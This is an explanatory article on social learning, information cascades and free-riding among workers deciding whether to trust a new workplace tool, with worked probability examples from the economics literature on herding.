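# Herding and free-riding when workers must judge whether a new technology can be trusted

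## What goes wrong when nobody yet knows whether a new tool can be trusted?

In economics, social learning means people revising their beliefs after watching what others do, seeing how it turned out, or talking to them. It matters a great deal when a new technology reaches a workplace, because each worker then knows a little about it but not enough to judge it. Formal study dates mostly from 1992, when Abhijit Banerjee, and separately Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, published models of people who choose one after another and can see earlier choices. In both models, people who reason correctly and have plenty of good evidence between them can settle together on the wrong choice. An older body of theory, on public goods, explains why a group may never collect the evidence at all.

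### Ten workers and one tool

A firm gives ten workers a new tool that is either good for all of them or bad for all of them. Each worker can adopt the tool or reject it and keep working the old way. Before seeing any evidence, everyone puts the probability that the tool is good at 0.5. This probability is the prior, written π.

Each worker also has a private signal, which is evidence about the tool that the others cannot see. One worker tried the tool on an old file whose answer she knew, and another has a friend at a firm that dropped it. These signals are weak. A good tool produces a favourable signal with probability 0.7, and a bad tool produces an unfavourable one with the same probability, so the signal accuracy p is 0.7 and the error rate ε is 0.3. Apart from the value of p, this is the simplest model in the survey by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), *Information Cascades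 and Social Learning*.

Bayes' rule fixes how far a signal should move a belief. The rule is easiest to use with odds, the probability that the tool is good divided by the probability that it is bad. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) calls the odds ratio rule, it runs:

odds after the signal = odds before it × (chance of that signal if the tool is good ÷ chance of it if the tool is bad)

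With an even prior, the odds start at 1. A favourable signal multiplies them by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, which gives a probability of 0.70. A second favourable signal raises the odds to 49 to 9, or a probability of 0.845. An unfavourable signal multiplies the odds by 3/7, so one signal of each kind brings the belief back to 0.50. When signals are symmetrical like this, only the difference between the numbers of favourable and unfavourable signals matters. The table adds a second column for workers who start out more hopeful.

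| Signals known to the worker | Belief from a prior of 0.5 | Belief from a prior of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One favourable | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| One unfavourable | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| One of each | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Two favourable | 0.845 | 0.96 |
| Two unfavourable | 0.155 | 0.42 |
| Five favourable, four unfavourable | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Six favourable, three unfavourable | 0.93 | 0.98 |

A worker who starts out optimistic about a tool will still think it is probably good after one unfavourable signal, while the same signal would lead a neutral colleague to think it is probably bad.

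How confident a worker must be before adopting a tool depends on the stakes. In the ten-worker office, a worker gains as much from a good tool as she loses from a bad one, so she should adopt whenever her belief that the tool is good is above 0.5. *Coordinated Shirking in Technology Adoption* (Tenev, 2025) instead sets output at 1 for the old way of working, 0 for a bad tool and 1 + g for a good one. Adopting then raises expected output only if the belief times (1 + g) is more than 1. If g is 0.25, the belief has to be above 0.8, which would take two favourable signals from an even prior.

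If nine of the ten workers share their signals and go with the majority, they will be right with probability 0.901, compared with 0.784 for three signals and 0.837 for five. A tenth signal would not improve the odds, because it can only widen a lead, narrow it, or turn a five-to-four split into a tie that has to be settled by a coin toss. A worker on her own is wrong three times in ten, while the group is wrong about one time in ten, with no new evidence. The 90% is an average, though. About a quarter of the time the nine split five to four, and then the group should be no more confident than a worker with a single signal.

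The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows, and approaches certainty, if every member is more often right than wrong and their errors are independent. Independence is the harder condition to meet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), people who have never spoken to each other can still make the same mistake because of a shared cause, such as a common piece of evidence. If all nine workers formed their view at the same sales demonstration, the office has one signal and counts it nine times. The majority is then right only as often as that signal, 70% of the time, even if the vote is unanimous.

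### Evidence that exists but does not travel

The ten workers can reach 90% only if they share what they know, and in most offices they share much less. A worker can see that a colleague uses the tool, but usually not why. Bikhchandani and colleagues build their survey around this difference. If everyone can see all the earlier signals, the public belief (the probability that the tool is good, judged only from what everyone can see) gets arbitrarily close to the truth as the group grows. If people can see only each other's choices, it can stall well short of the truth.

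Workers' choices can reveal only part of what they know, for two reasons. First, a worker who puts the probability that the tool can be trusted at 0.55 and one who puts it at 0.99 both adopt it, and an observer can't tell them apart. Second, Palasek (2014), in *Non-Cooperativity in Bayesian Social Learning*, quotes Banerjee's point that the more a person uses the information in other people's decisions, the less her own decision responds to what she herself knows, and the less others can learn from it. The first worker's choice reveals her signal exactly, but later choices rest partly on earlier ones. At some point they may stop depending on private signals altogether, which is called an information cascade.

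Economists describe this loss as an externality, an effect on people who had no part in the decision. Externalities can be harmful, like pollution, or beneficial, as when a beekeeper's bees pollinate a neighbour's orchard. An information externality is the effect of one person's choice on what others can learn. *Value of Information in Social Learning* (2025) describes how a decision affects the decider's own outcome and also transmits information to those who decide later. Self-interest gives her a reason to consider only the first effect. A worker who drops her own doubts because three colleagues have adopted the tool may be making the best choice for herself, but the fifth worker to decide is worse off because he never learns that she had doubts.

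The problem is hard to fix because it arises even when nobody is careless or stupid. Palasek modelled people who watch each other across a network and found that the group learns most at a certain level of mutual observation, but each member has a strong incentive to depart from that level. He also cites work by the economist Xavier Vives, in which people learn better from each other under a benevolent organiser than when each follows only their own interest.

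Colleagues may also act alike because, for instance, files are easier to exchange when everybody uses the same program, or because the boss frowns on hold-outs. The ten-worker example leaves out these motives and assumes that workers copy each other only because they treat each other's choices as evidence about the tool.

### Evidence that nobody gathers

So far each worker has received a signal about the tool without effort. Often she has to check the tool, which means spending effort to get a signal before adopting it. She might run it on cases with known answers or read through its output line by line. The problem is that other workers can benefit from her checking without doing any themselves.

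A public good, in the economists' sense, is something one person can use without leaving less for anyone else, and that nobody can be kept from using. Paul Samuelson described the first property in 1954 as "no subtractions from any other individual's consumption". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives national defence as the textbook case and counts scientific ideas as another. The finding that a tool is bad can also be a public good, because ten workers can act on it as easily as one, and nobody can be kept from using it once it has spread through the office. But the worker who ran the test can keep the result to herself, so it becomes a public good only when others hear about it.

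Free-riding is sharing the benefit of a public good while leaving the cost to others. The same encyclopedia entry gives the example of Bob and Sally, who would each value a radio station at 100. The station costs 150. If they split the bill, each comes out 25 ahead. If Bob pays alone, he loses 50 and Sally gains 100. If Sally contributes, Bob gets 100 by keeping his money and 25 by contributing. If she doesn't, he gets 0 by keeping it and −50 by contributing. Bob does better by keeping his money in either case, and so does Sally, so the station isn't built and both get 0 instead of 25. The same reasoning applies when the public good is a test of the tool.

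Free-riding does not always mean that nobody produces the good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* separates those cases from ones in which a few people produce it, less efficiently than the group could, while the rest ride free. According to the entry, trouble is likely when each person's benefit depends mainly on what others contribute, when each person gives up more by contributing than she gains from it, and when one person's decision hardly affects anyone else's. The problem gets worse as the group grows, as David Hume observed in 1739. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow, he wrote, because each knows that if he fails the whole project fails, but among a thousand each looks for an excuse and "would lay the whole burden on others". When a tool reaches a whole company at once, the group is large from the first day.

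### Telling the two failures apart

Bikhchandani and colleagues distinguish two information externalities, one in aggregating the evidence people already hold and one in generating new evidence. The two can look alike from outside. If all ten workers in an office check the tool but don't talk or watch one another, each follows the result of her own check and is right 70% of the time. If the ten talk freely but only one has checked, they all follow that one result and are also right 70% of the time. A manager who averaged accuracy over many such offices would see no difference.

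In the silent office, about three workers in ten choose wrongly, and the chance that all ten do is roughly six in a million. In the talkative office, the chance that all ten choose wrongly is 30%. The talkative office is much more dangerous for a firm that could survive a few people using a bad tool but not everybody using it.

The two failures also need different remedies. The silent office needs a meeting, after which its workers should be right about nine times in ten. Another meeting wouldn't help the talkative office, which has already shared its one signal and needs more workers to check the tool. Fixing one failure can also make the other worse, because a worker who expects to hear her colleagues' results has less reason to produce any of her own.

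### What one person's test can show another

All of this assumes that whether the tool can be trusted is a fact about the tool, which one person's test can reveal to others. Tenev's two examples fit well. A formula for pricing mortgage-backed securities that understates the risk of widespread defaults does so for every trader who uses it, and generative AI that invents legal citations is a hazard to other lawyers besides the one who got caught. An office chair is at the other extreme, because its merits depend on the user's back. People learn very little from a colleague's verdict on the chair, so nobody can free-ride on her trying it out.

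Many tools are sound for some tasks and unsound for others. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models an AI tool that has reliable knowledge at scattered points and has to guess in between. Its errors are largest in the middle of the widest gaps, and the user does not know where the gaps are. Gans compares the tool to a bridge with spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing spends 80% of the walk on the long ones, so the average span underfoot is 6.8 metres. A tester who counts each span equally will therefore underestimate the risk to people crossing. The model is a deliberate simplification, but real AI tools are uneven too. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, found that GPT-4, a model from 2023, helped management consultants on some tasks and hurt them on others. On a problem that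 the researchers had picked to hit its blind spots, consultants without AI were right 84% of the time and those with it 60 to 70%, as one of the researchers, Ethan Mollick, wrote on his site One Useful Thing.

In the ten-worker office, this makes a colleague's experience weaker evidence for you. If half the time the tool performs on her task just as it would on yours, and its performance on the two tasks is otherwise unrelated, her favourable signal lifts your belief from 0.50 to 0.60, whereas your own would lift it to 0.70. Munshi (2004), in *Social learning in a heterogeneous population*, studied new wheat and rice varieties in India's Green Revolution and argued that farmers learn less from their neighbours when a crop's performance depends on conditions that others cannot observe. Growing conditions varied more in the rice regions, so a neighbour's good harvest was weaker evidence about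 one's own field there than in the wheat regions.

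## When is it rational to follow colleagues against your own evidence?

A worker should go against her own evidence when she can infer more from her colleagues' choices than from that evidence. In the ten-worker office, where each private signal is right with probability 0.7, this happens once the public belief rises above 0.7 or falls below 0.3. Two colleagues' choices can be enough to move it past either threshold. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows why with a short example.

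Workers decide one after another, in an order everybody knows. As in the ten-worker office, the prior is even and the stakes are equal. Each worker gets one free signal and can see what every earlier colleague chose, but not what any of them knew. A worker who is exactly undecided tosses a coin. Everyone reasons correctly and knows that the others do too.

### Ann, Bob and Carol

In their 2021 survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues call the first three workers Ann, Bob and Carol. Ann has only her own signal, so she adopts the tool if that signal is favourable and rejects it if not. Anyone who sees her choice can therefore infer her signal.

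If Ann adopts, Bob knows of one favourable signal besides his own. If his is also favourable, he puts the probability that the tool is good at 0.845 and adopts. If his is unfavourable, the two signals cancel, the probability returns to 0.50, and he tosses a coin. His adoption is therefore weaker evidence than Ann's. Bob adopts with probability 0.85 if the tool is good (0.7, plus half of 0.3) and 0.65 if it is bad (0.3, plus half of 0.7). By the odds rule, Ann's adoption multiplies the odds that the tool is good by 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, while Bob's multiplies them by only 0.85/0.65, or 1.31.

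Carol sees that Ann and Bob both adopted the tool. The odds are now 2.33 × 1.31, or 3.05 to 1, which gives a public belief of 0.753. If her own signal is unfavourable, it cancels Ann's favourable one, leaving only the weak evidence of Bob's choice, at odds of 1.31 to 1. Her probability that the tool can be trusted is still 0.57, so she adopts it. If Ann and Bob had both rejected the tool, the same arithmetic would have led Carol to reject it whatever her signal.

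| Choices the worker can see | Public belief | Belief with a favourable signal | Belief with an unfavourable signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.70, adopts | 0.30, rejects |
| One adoption | 0.70 | 0.845, adopts | 0.50, tosses a coin |
| One adoption, then one rejection | 0.50 | 0.70, adopts | 0.30, rejects |
| Two adoptions | 0.753 | 0.88, adopts | 0.57, adopts |
| Ten adoptions | 0.753 | 0.88, adopts | 0.57, adopts |

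Ann and Bob make the same choice with probability 0.79. If the tool is good, both adopt it with probability 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595, and both reject it with probability 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195. If it is bad, the two figures swap. In the remaining 21% of cases, one adopts and the other rejects, so Carol can tell that their signals were opposed. She then starts with a 0.50 probability that the tool is good, as Ann did, and the fourth worker, Dan, is in the position Bob was in.

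### What Dan learns from Carol

After two adoptions, Carol adopts whichever signal she gets. Her adoption was certain whether the tool was good or bad, so Dan should multiply his odds by 1, and the public belief stays at 0.753. Dan faces the same decision Carol did, so he also adopts whatever his signal, as does everyone after him. Adoptions from the third onward therefore add no evidence about the tool. This is an information cascade, and in this model nothing inside the group can end it.

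*Learning to Unlearn* (2025) compares a rational observer, whose belief stops changing when the cascade begins, with a naive one, who treats each new adoption as fresh evidence and grows more confident without limit. In the ten-worker office, an observer who counted each adoption as one favourable signal would put the probability that the tool can be trusted at 0.9998 after ten adoptions, while the correct figure would still be 0.753.

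A herd is a run of people who all act alike from some point on, and it can form without a cascade. If ten workers each had a favourable signal and shared it with the others, they would all adopt the tool, and they would be right to feel confident. In the simple model a cascade always produces a herd, but Bikhchandani and colleagues point out in a revised version of their survey that this is not true in every model. A manager who sees ten people using the tool can't tell from that alone whether their choices reflect ten signals or two.

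Cascades start quickly. When each worker's signal is right 70% of the time, an average of about two and a half workers choose before a cascade begins, and the chance that ten workers choose without starting one is 0.21⁵, or about 0.04%. Better signals start cascades sooner, but even when signals are barely better than guesses, the chance of no cascade after ten workers is below 0.1%. This is because a cascade begins once the public evidence is slightly stronger than one person's signal, even if the group is far from sure.

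### How often the crowd is right

A cascade starts with the first pair of workers, taken two by two from the front, who make the same choice. The probability that a given pair agrees on the right choice is p × (p + (1 − p)/2), which simplifies to p(p + 1)/2. The probability that it agrees at all is 1 − p(1 − p), or 1 − p + p². Dividing the first by the second gives the chance that the cascade is correct:

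P(correct cascade) = p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)]

At p = 0.7 this is 1.19/1.58, or 0.753. It equals the public belief after two adoptions, as it should, because a worker who knows the rules can calculate how far to trust the crowd.

| Signal accuracy p | Right when deciding alone | Right in a cascade | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.566 | 4% |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.632 | 8% |
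| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.753 | 18% |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.857 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.940 | 40% |

The last column follows a measure in the 2021 survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues. If people could see all earlier signals, late choosers would almost always be right, so the most a worker could gain from her colleagues is the difference between p and 1. The column gives the share of that possible gain she gets by watching their choices. The share is always below one half, however good the signals are, and it falls towards zero as they get worse. In this model, people with the weakest evidence of their own therefore get the smallest share of what they could learn from each other, even though they have the most to learn.

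With signals as accurate as those in the ten-worker office, three workers who compare notes and go with the majority are right 78.4% of the time. A thousand workers who only watch each other are right about 75.3% of the time, even though a majority vote of ninety-nine of their signals would be right more than 99.99% of the time.

Watching colleagues makes no worker less accurate. Ann and Bob are each right 70% of the time, as they would be alone. Carol and Dan are each right 74.2% of the time, and the fifth and sixth workers 75.1%. But watching makes the workers more likely to all be wrong together. In the silent office, all ten chose wrongly about six times in a million. When they choose in turn and watch, all ten are wrong whenever Ann and Bob both are, which is 19.5% of the time.

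### The same signals in another order

Suppose two of the first four signals are favourable and two are not. If the favourable ones come first, Ann and Bob adopt and everybody follows. If the unfavourable ones come first, everybody rejects. The evidence is the same in both cases, and the outcomes differ only because the signals came in a different order. Economists call this path dependence.

A cascade can override quite strong evidence. If ten workers shared seven favourable signals and three unfavourable ones, they would put the probability that the tool can be trusted at 0.97. But if two of the unfavourable signals belong to Ann and Bob, who choose first, all ten workers reject the tool, and the seven favourable signals are never revealed. Sometimes the outcome depends on chance. When Ann's signal is favourable and Bob's is not, the evidence Bob has is evenly balanced, so he flips a coin.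 If it lands heads, he adopts the tool and so does everyone after him. If it lands tails, he rejects it, and Carol, who chooses third, relies only on her own signal, as Ann did.

Two offices with the same tool and similar staff may therefore settle on opposite habits, and an outsider will find no difference between them to explain it. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggested in 1992 that something like this had happened with tonsillectomy, which surgeons performed on millions of children for decades without controlled studies to support it. In England in 1938, some regions had half the national rate of the operation and others three times that rate, and investigators could find no cause except variation in "medical opinion". A few early choices in each region could have produced that pattern, but so could a persuasive teacher in one hospital, fees, or patients' expectations, and the regional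 rates alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

### One new signal can end a long run

Suppose five hundred workers in a row have adopted the tool, and an outside laboratory then publishes an unfavourable test. The test is only as accurate as one worker's signal, which is right 70% of the time, but everyone can see it, so the public belief falls from 0.753 to 0.57. If the next worker's own signal is unfavourable, her belief falls to 0.36 and she rejects the tool. If it is favourable, she adopts. Her choice now depends on her own signal, so later workers can learn from it again.

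The five hundred adoptions don't make the cascade harder to break, because 498 of them added nothing to the evidence. A public test has only to offset the choice of the last person before the cascade began, "even if millions subsequently imitated", as the 1992 paper puts it. The test can even be less accurate than a private signal. In this example, one that is right 57% of the time would be enough.

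When a cascade breaks, the group can fall back into the same mistake or abandon a correct choice. If everyone has been adopting a bad tool, one unfavourable public signal of accuracy 0.7 eventually leads to a cascade of rejection 62% of the time, and otherwise the group goes back to adopting it. If the tool is good, the same signal turns the group against it 11% of the time. Repeated news is much more effective. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that with signals right 75% of the time, the thousandth person is in a correct cascade with probability 0.81 if there is no public news, 0.86 if one public signal appears per thousand people on average, and 0.98 if ten do.

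Fragility also helps distinguish cascades from other causes of conformity. Where people act alike because the boss punishes hold-outs, or because they need to exchange files, the pressure to join grows with the number who have joined, whereas a cascade is as easy to upset after a thousand people as after three. The 1992 paper cites a New Mexico village as a possible case of a wrong cascade that corrected itself. There, 84 growers were offered a hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as their old seed. None grew it in 1945, 60% did in 1947, and only 3% did in 1949, because the villagers had decided that it tasted worse. But by then they had eaten the corn, which is far better evidence than the weak public signal in the model, and almost any theory in which people learn from experience would predict the same reversal.

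A change in the tool, or even the suspicion of one, can have the same effect as news about it. In another of the 1992 examples, there is a 10% chance that the quality of the thing on offer, good or bad, is redrawn at random after the hundredth person. Half the redraws match the original, so the quality changes only 5% of the time. But if signals are right 90% of the time, the group's behaviour reverses more than 9% of the time, because people are just unsure enough of the old cascade to go back to their own signals, which sometimes mislead them. The amount of suspicion needed depends on the signals. In the ten-worker office, where workers have less reason to trust their own signals, the chance of a redraw would have to exceed 21% before anyone went back to using their own.

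### Banerjee's dial

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, reached a similar conclusion in another way. In his example, 100 people choose in turn between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone starts out believing that A is better with probability 51%, and each person has one equally reliable signal. Ninety-nine of the signals favour B, but the person whose signal favours A arrives first and goes to A. The second person's signal cancels hers, so he relies on the initial 51% and also goes to A. He would have gone there with either signal, so the third person learns nothing from him and faces the same choice. All 100 end up in the restaurant that is almost certainly worse. One choice is enough to start this cascade because the initial belief slightly favours A and so breaks the tie, whereas in the ten-worker office a coin would break it.

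In his formal model, people choose from a continuous line of options rather than between two restaurants. Exactly one option pays, and a near miss earns nothing. Each person has a signal with probability α. The signal names one option, and it is true with probability β and otherwise completely random. People without a signal copy someone who has already chosen.

Two people with false signals would practically never name the same point, so two people with signals who agree are almost certainly right. But an observer can't tell agreement from copying. Suppose Ann picks a point, Bob picks the same one, and Carol has a signal for a different point. Ann must have had a signal, which is as likely to be true as Carol's. Bob may have had no signal and copied her, but he may also have had the same signal, which makes Ann's point more likely than Carol's by a factor of 1 + αβ/(1 − α), where α is the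 share of people with signals and β is the share of signals that are true. If both shares are one half, the factor is 1.5. Carol therefore drops her signal, and from then on everyone does the same unless their signal matches a point that somebody has already picked.

The probability that nobody ever finds the right point, however large the group, is

(1 − α)(1 − β) / [1 − α(1 − β)]

With α and β both at one half, the chance that nobody finds the right point is one in three. If everyone had chosen without seeing what others did, a quarter of the group would have found the right point, and in a large group somebody almost certainly would have. Copying therefore helps the average person here, because two times in three the right point turns up early and the crowd settles on it. But copying also creates the one-in-three risk that everyone misses it, and adding more people doesn't reduce that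 risk.

Banerjee then showed that the group could do better still if the first few people had to choose without seeing one another's choices. As soon as two of them agree, everyone else knows which option is right. People who did not yet know their places in the queue might all vote for such a rule. He also found that a modest bonus for whoever finds the right option first does not change the herding. A large bonus makes people follow their own signals for longer, but in a large enough group they still end up following the crowd.

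In both 1992 models, the available choices are too coarse to express what people know. Banerjee expected herding to weaken if people could vary how much they invested, but noted that real choices are often coarse too, since machines come in only a few sizes.

### Sound reasoning, poor results

Everyone in these models acts rationally. Carol has a 57% chance of being right if she ignores her unfavourable signal and a 43% chance if she follows it. To isolate why learning stops, Bikhchandani and colleagues compared workers who see only earlier choices with otherwise identical workers who also see earlier signals. Given the same signals, the two groups act identically until a cascade starts. From then on, workers who see only choices learn nothing more, while those who see signals keep learning, so a long enough run of unfavourable ones will change their minds.

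*Logical Models of Informational Cascades* (Baltag, Christoff and colleagues, 2013) proves that a cascade can form even among people who reason perfectly. In its model, players take turns guessing which of two urns is in a room, after each has privately drawn a ball that indicates the correct urn two times out of three. The players have unlimited ability to reason about what the others know, and they know that they might be in a cascade. If a player draws a black ball after two guesses for the mostly white urn, that urn is still twice as likely as the other. She should therefore guess it too, even if she knows she is in a cascade. Cascades also form when players simply count the evidence for each side without using probability theory. They stop when players must announce their evidence along with their guesses.

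Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks, in *The Independence Thesis*, argue that rational individuals can form irrational groups, and vice versa. Cascades are an example of the first case. They may also seem to illustrate the second, because a worker who sticks to her own signal is right less often herself but makes those behind her right more often. But Rich and Liu (2024), in *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, doubt that such stubbornness is irrational, and they measured its effects. They simulated 400,000 rounds of the urn game with ten players, in which anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced goes by her own ball instead of tossing a coin. The third player is right 74% of the time if she uses all her evidence and 67% of the time if she always reports her own ball. Always reporting her own ball doesn't help the fourth player, but the fifth to tenth each gain two or three percentage points.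 Their gains add up to 14 points, compared with her loss of 7.

Rich and Liu compare this to the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each of two players does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. In a single round, the third player has no selfish reason to give up her 7 points. She may have a reason if the same people play many rounds in shifting order, because she will usually be among those who benefit when someone else is third. If every place is equally likely and everyone cooperates, the group's net gain of 7 points averages 0.7 points a round for each of the ten players. However, *Do Informational Cascades Happen with Non-myopic Agents?* (2019) models people who look beyond the present choice and could decide to reveal what they know, and finds that cascades still form, and fairly early.

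The arrangement that Rich and Liu describe also depends on people taking turns. They calculate that it fails once a player expects to be the one making the sacrifice in three or more of every ten rounds that affect her. A few keen employees who try every new tool before their colleagues are in that position. They would make most of the sacrifices that honest signals require and get little of the benefit, so on this argument they have no selfish reason to keep reporting what they privately think.

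## What makes a herd more or less likely to be right?

In the ten-worker office, a crowd of any size is right about 75% of the time, barely better than one worker alone. This limit comes from the simple cascade model's assumptions that signals are all equally weak, the choice is yes or no, nobody sees how the work turned out, and everyone has separate evidence about a tool that never changes. Relaxing these assumptions one at a time can raise the crowd's accuracy almost to certainty or lower it to that of a single signal.

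### Evidence strong enough to break ranks

Most workers have only a vague impression of the tool, but one may have run it on a hundred cases she had already solved by hand. Smith and Sørensen (2000), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, showed when such people can correct a wrong consensus. Signals, meaning each person's private evidence, are bounded if there is a limit to how far any one of them can move a belief. They are unbounded if there is always some chance of a signal strong enough to outweigh the group's view, however confident the group has become. When a tool is either good or bad, people with unbounded signals always settle on the right choice eventually, while people with bounded signals can settle permanently on the wrong one.

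Suppose each worker's evidence is a score between 0 and 1, equal to the probability she would give that the tool is good if she started with an even prior. Scores near 0 or 1 are rare but possible, so these signals are unbounded. A worker judging alone is right 75% of the time. If workers choose in turn and the first n all adopt, the odds that the tool is good are 2n + 1 to 1. After ten adoptions the odds are 21 to 1, a public belief of 0.955.

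After ten adoptions, the eleventh worker will reject the tool only if her score is below 0.045. That happens 9% of the time if the tool is bad and 0.2% of the time if it is good. Everybody knows she would reject it only on very strong evidence, so one rejection outweighs the ten adoptions and cuts the public belief that the tool is good from 0.955 to 0.33. The first ten workers all adopt a bad tool 3.1% of the time in this model, compared with 15.6% in the simple cascade model, where signals are also right 75% of the time.

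Learning of this kind can still be very slow. The probability that the first n workers all adopt a bad tool is roughly 1/(πn), or 0.3% for a hundred workers. Somebody usually rejects the tool almost at once, but this probability shrinks so slowly as n grows that rare long runs of adoption make the average wait for the first rejection infinite. *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning* (2026) gives a threshold that depends on how common near-conclusive signals are. Roughly, learning is inefficient if signals that leave half as much doubt are at most half as common, and the example is exactly at that threshold.

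Now suppose the same scores can move a worker with an even prior only as far as 0.25 or 0.75. If everyone adopts, the public belief goes from 0.50 to 0.625, 0.68 and 0.71, and approaches 0.75 without reaching it. No worker ignores her signal completely, but each adoption raises the public belief by less than the one before. Economists call this a limit cascade. The group ends up right 75% of the time, compared with 62.5% for a worker on her own, and it can stay wrong for ever.

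As Bikhchandani and colleagues point out, an observer can't tell from the data whether extremely strong signals are extremely rare or never occur. The rule also assumes that a tool is either good or bad. With more possibilities, according to *Beyond Unbounded Beliefs* (2021), whether people learn depends on their preferences as well as their evidence. Smith and Sørensen found that even with two possibilities, learning can stall without a herd forming when people want different things from a tool. Choices stay split between adopting and rejecting, and the record of past choices is no longer enough for anyone to judge whether the tool is good.

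### Using the tool a little or a lot

If a worker could use the tool for any share of her files, and did best by matching that share to her confidence in the tool, colleagues could infer her confidence from the share she chose, and no cascade would form.

Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the cases in between, where workers choose from a limited set of levels of use. In their example, the ideal is to use a good tool for everything and a bad one for nothing. A worker's loss is the square of her distance from that ideal, so she picks the available level closest to the probability she gives to the tool being good. The levels are evenly spaced, and signals are right 70% of the time. A worker torn between two levels follows her own signal, which makes even the yes-or-no case more accurate than it would be if she tossed a coin.

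| Levels of use on offer | When a cascade starts | How often the group settles on the right extreme |
|---|---|---|
| None, all | After a lead of two signals | 84.5% |
| None, half, all | At once, with everyone at half | Never |
| None, a third, two thirds, all | After a lead of three | 92.7% |
| None, a quarter, half, three quarters, all | After a lead of four | 96.7% |

The second row is an exception. With a favourable signal, Ann's belief is 0.7. Using the tool for everything has an expected loss of 0.3, while using it for half her files has a certain loss of 0.25, so she chooses half. She would also choose half with an unfavourable signal, so nobody learns anything from her choice, and everyone after her does the same. Offering a compromise option can therefore be worse than not offering one. When signals are right only 51% of the time, even forty-nine levels do no better than three,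 because one half is still the level closest to Ann's belief.

### Seeing how the work turned out

Herds are often more likely to be right when workers can see the results of each other's choices, because others will eventually see a bad tool perform badly. But workers can still miss the best tool. Suppose one tool is worth either 1 or −1 and another either 2 or −2, and everyone sees a tool's value as soon as someone uses it. If early evidence favours the first tool and it proves to be worth 1, workers may stay with it and never find out whether the other was worth 2.

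People often see a colleague's results but not how she got them. A manager, for example, may read a report without knowing whether the analyst used the tool. *Learning from Others’ Outcomes* (Wolitzky, 2018) studies this case and finds that learning depends on what the tool is for. If it might improve results, people with enough observations and enough time adopt it where it works and reject it where it doesn't. If it saves money or effort but gives somewhat worse results, they never fully learn whether to adopt it, however many results they see.

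His main example is fertiliser. Suppose 10% of maize crops fail with a full dose, and either 20% or 30% fail with half a dose, depending on the soil. Half a dose saves enough money to be worth using if 20% of crops fail, but not if 30% do. If farmers had learned perfectly, they would use half a dose only on soil where it pays, so 20% of crops would fail there and 10% elsewhere. A good harvest next door would then be evidence against the half dose, because good harvests would be more common where it doesn't pay.

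Farmers who know little never reach that point. They start by trying the half dose because it looks promising, and at that stage a good harvest is evidence in its favour. To reach the efficient outcome, they would have to pass through a stage where they learn nothing from harvests, because harvests are equally good on both kinds of soil. New farmers at that stage would fall back on their initial belief and try the half dose, which would push the group back. In this example, the best they can do is for everyone to use the half dose where it pays and half of them to use it where it doesn't. An office tool that saves time but lets through a few more errors has the same structure.

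Wolitzky offers this as one reason cost-saving technologies spread poorly. He cites a review of medical innovations in which 72% of the results showed higher quality at higher cost, and only 1.6% showed lower quality at lower cost. But he notes that this pattern has many other possible explanations.

In *Sequential Social Learning from Outcomes*, Danenberg and Wolitzky (2026) studied the problem with workers who choose one after another, as in the ten-worker office. In one example, a job goes well three times in four if the worker made the right choice about the tool, and one time in four if she made the wrong one. Colleagues see only how the job went. When the public belief is 0.5, workers go by their own signals and are right equally often whether the tool is good or bad. Good results are then equally common in both cases, so colleagues learn nothing about the tool from the results.

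Workers can easily escape this trap when their private signals are weak. Once the public belief moves slightly off 0.5, nearly everyone makes the same choice, so colleagues know what was chosen and can interpret the results. If signals are strong, workers keep choosing on their own evidence, nobody can guess what the others did, and the public belief can get stuck. In the example, this starts to happen once signals can move a worker's belief from 0.5 to below about 0.3 or above about 0.7. More accurate private evidence can therefore leave people worse off in the long run, until it becomes so accurate that they no longer need each other. This result is specific to people choosing one after another. In Wolitzky's earlier model, where people sample results from a large population, stronger private signals help.

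### An expert who goes first

Putting the best-informed person first can make later workers less likely to be right. Suppose all the workers' signals are right 70% of the time except Ann's, which is right 71% of the time, and everybody knows this. If Bob's signal contradicts her choice, he follows her instead of tossing a coin, because her signal is slightly stronger. Carol therefore learns nothing from Bob's choice and follows Ann too, as does everyone after her. Everyone is then right 71% of the time. Compared with an office where Ann's signal is no better than the others', she and Bob each gain a percentage point, but the fifth and sixth workers drop from 75.1% to 71%. The latest workers would benefit from Ann going first only if her signal were right more than 75.3% of the time.

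If Ann goes second, she and the worker ahead of her each reveal a signal. When the two signals agree, the third worker can be 85% sure. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, and that some modern courts, including US Navy courts, do something similar.

An expert who chooses later can also reveal her expertise by going against earlier choices. If two tourists pick a restaurant and a third person then avoids it, that person is more likely to be a local who knows the food is bad, so a newcomer may do better to follow the minority.

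A public report that everyone reads before Ann chooses can make the herd less likely to be right, just as an early expert can. The table gives how often late workers in the ten-worker office choose correctly when their own signals are right 70% of the time.

| Accuracy of the public report | How often late workers are right |
|---|---|
| No report | 75.3% |
| 60% | 78.0% |
| 69% | 80.4% |
| 71% | 71% |
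| 75% | 75% |
| 80% | 80% |

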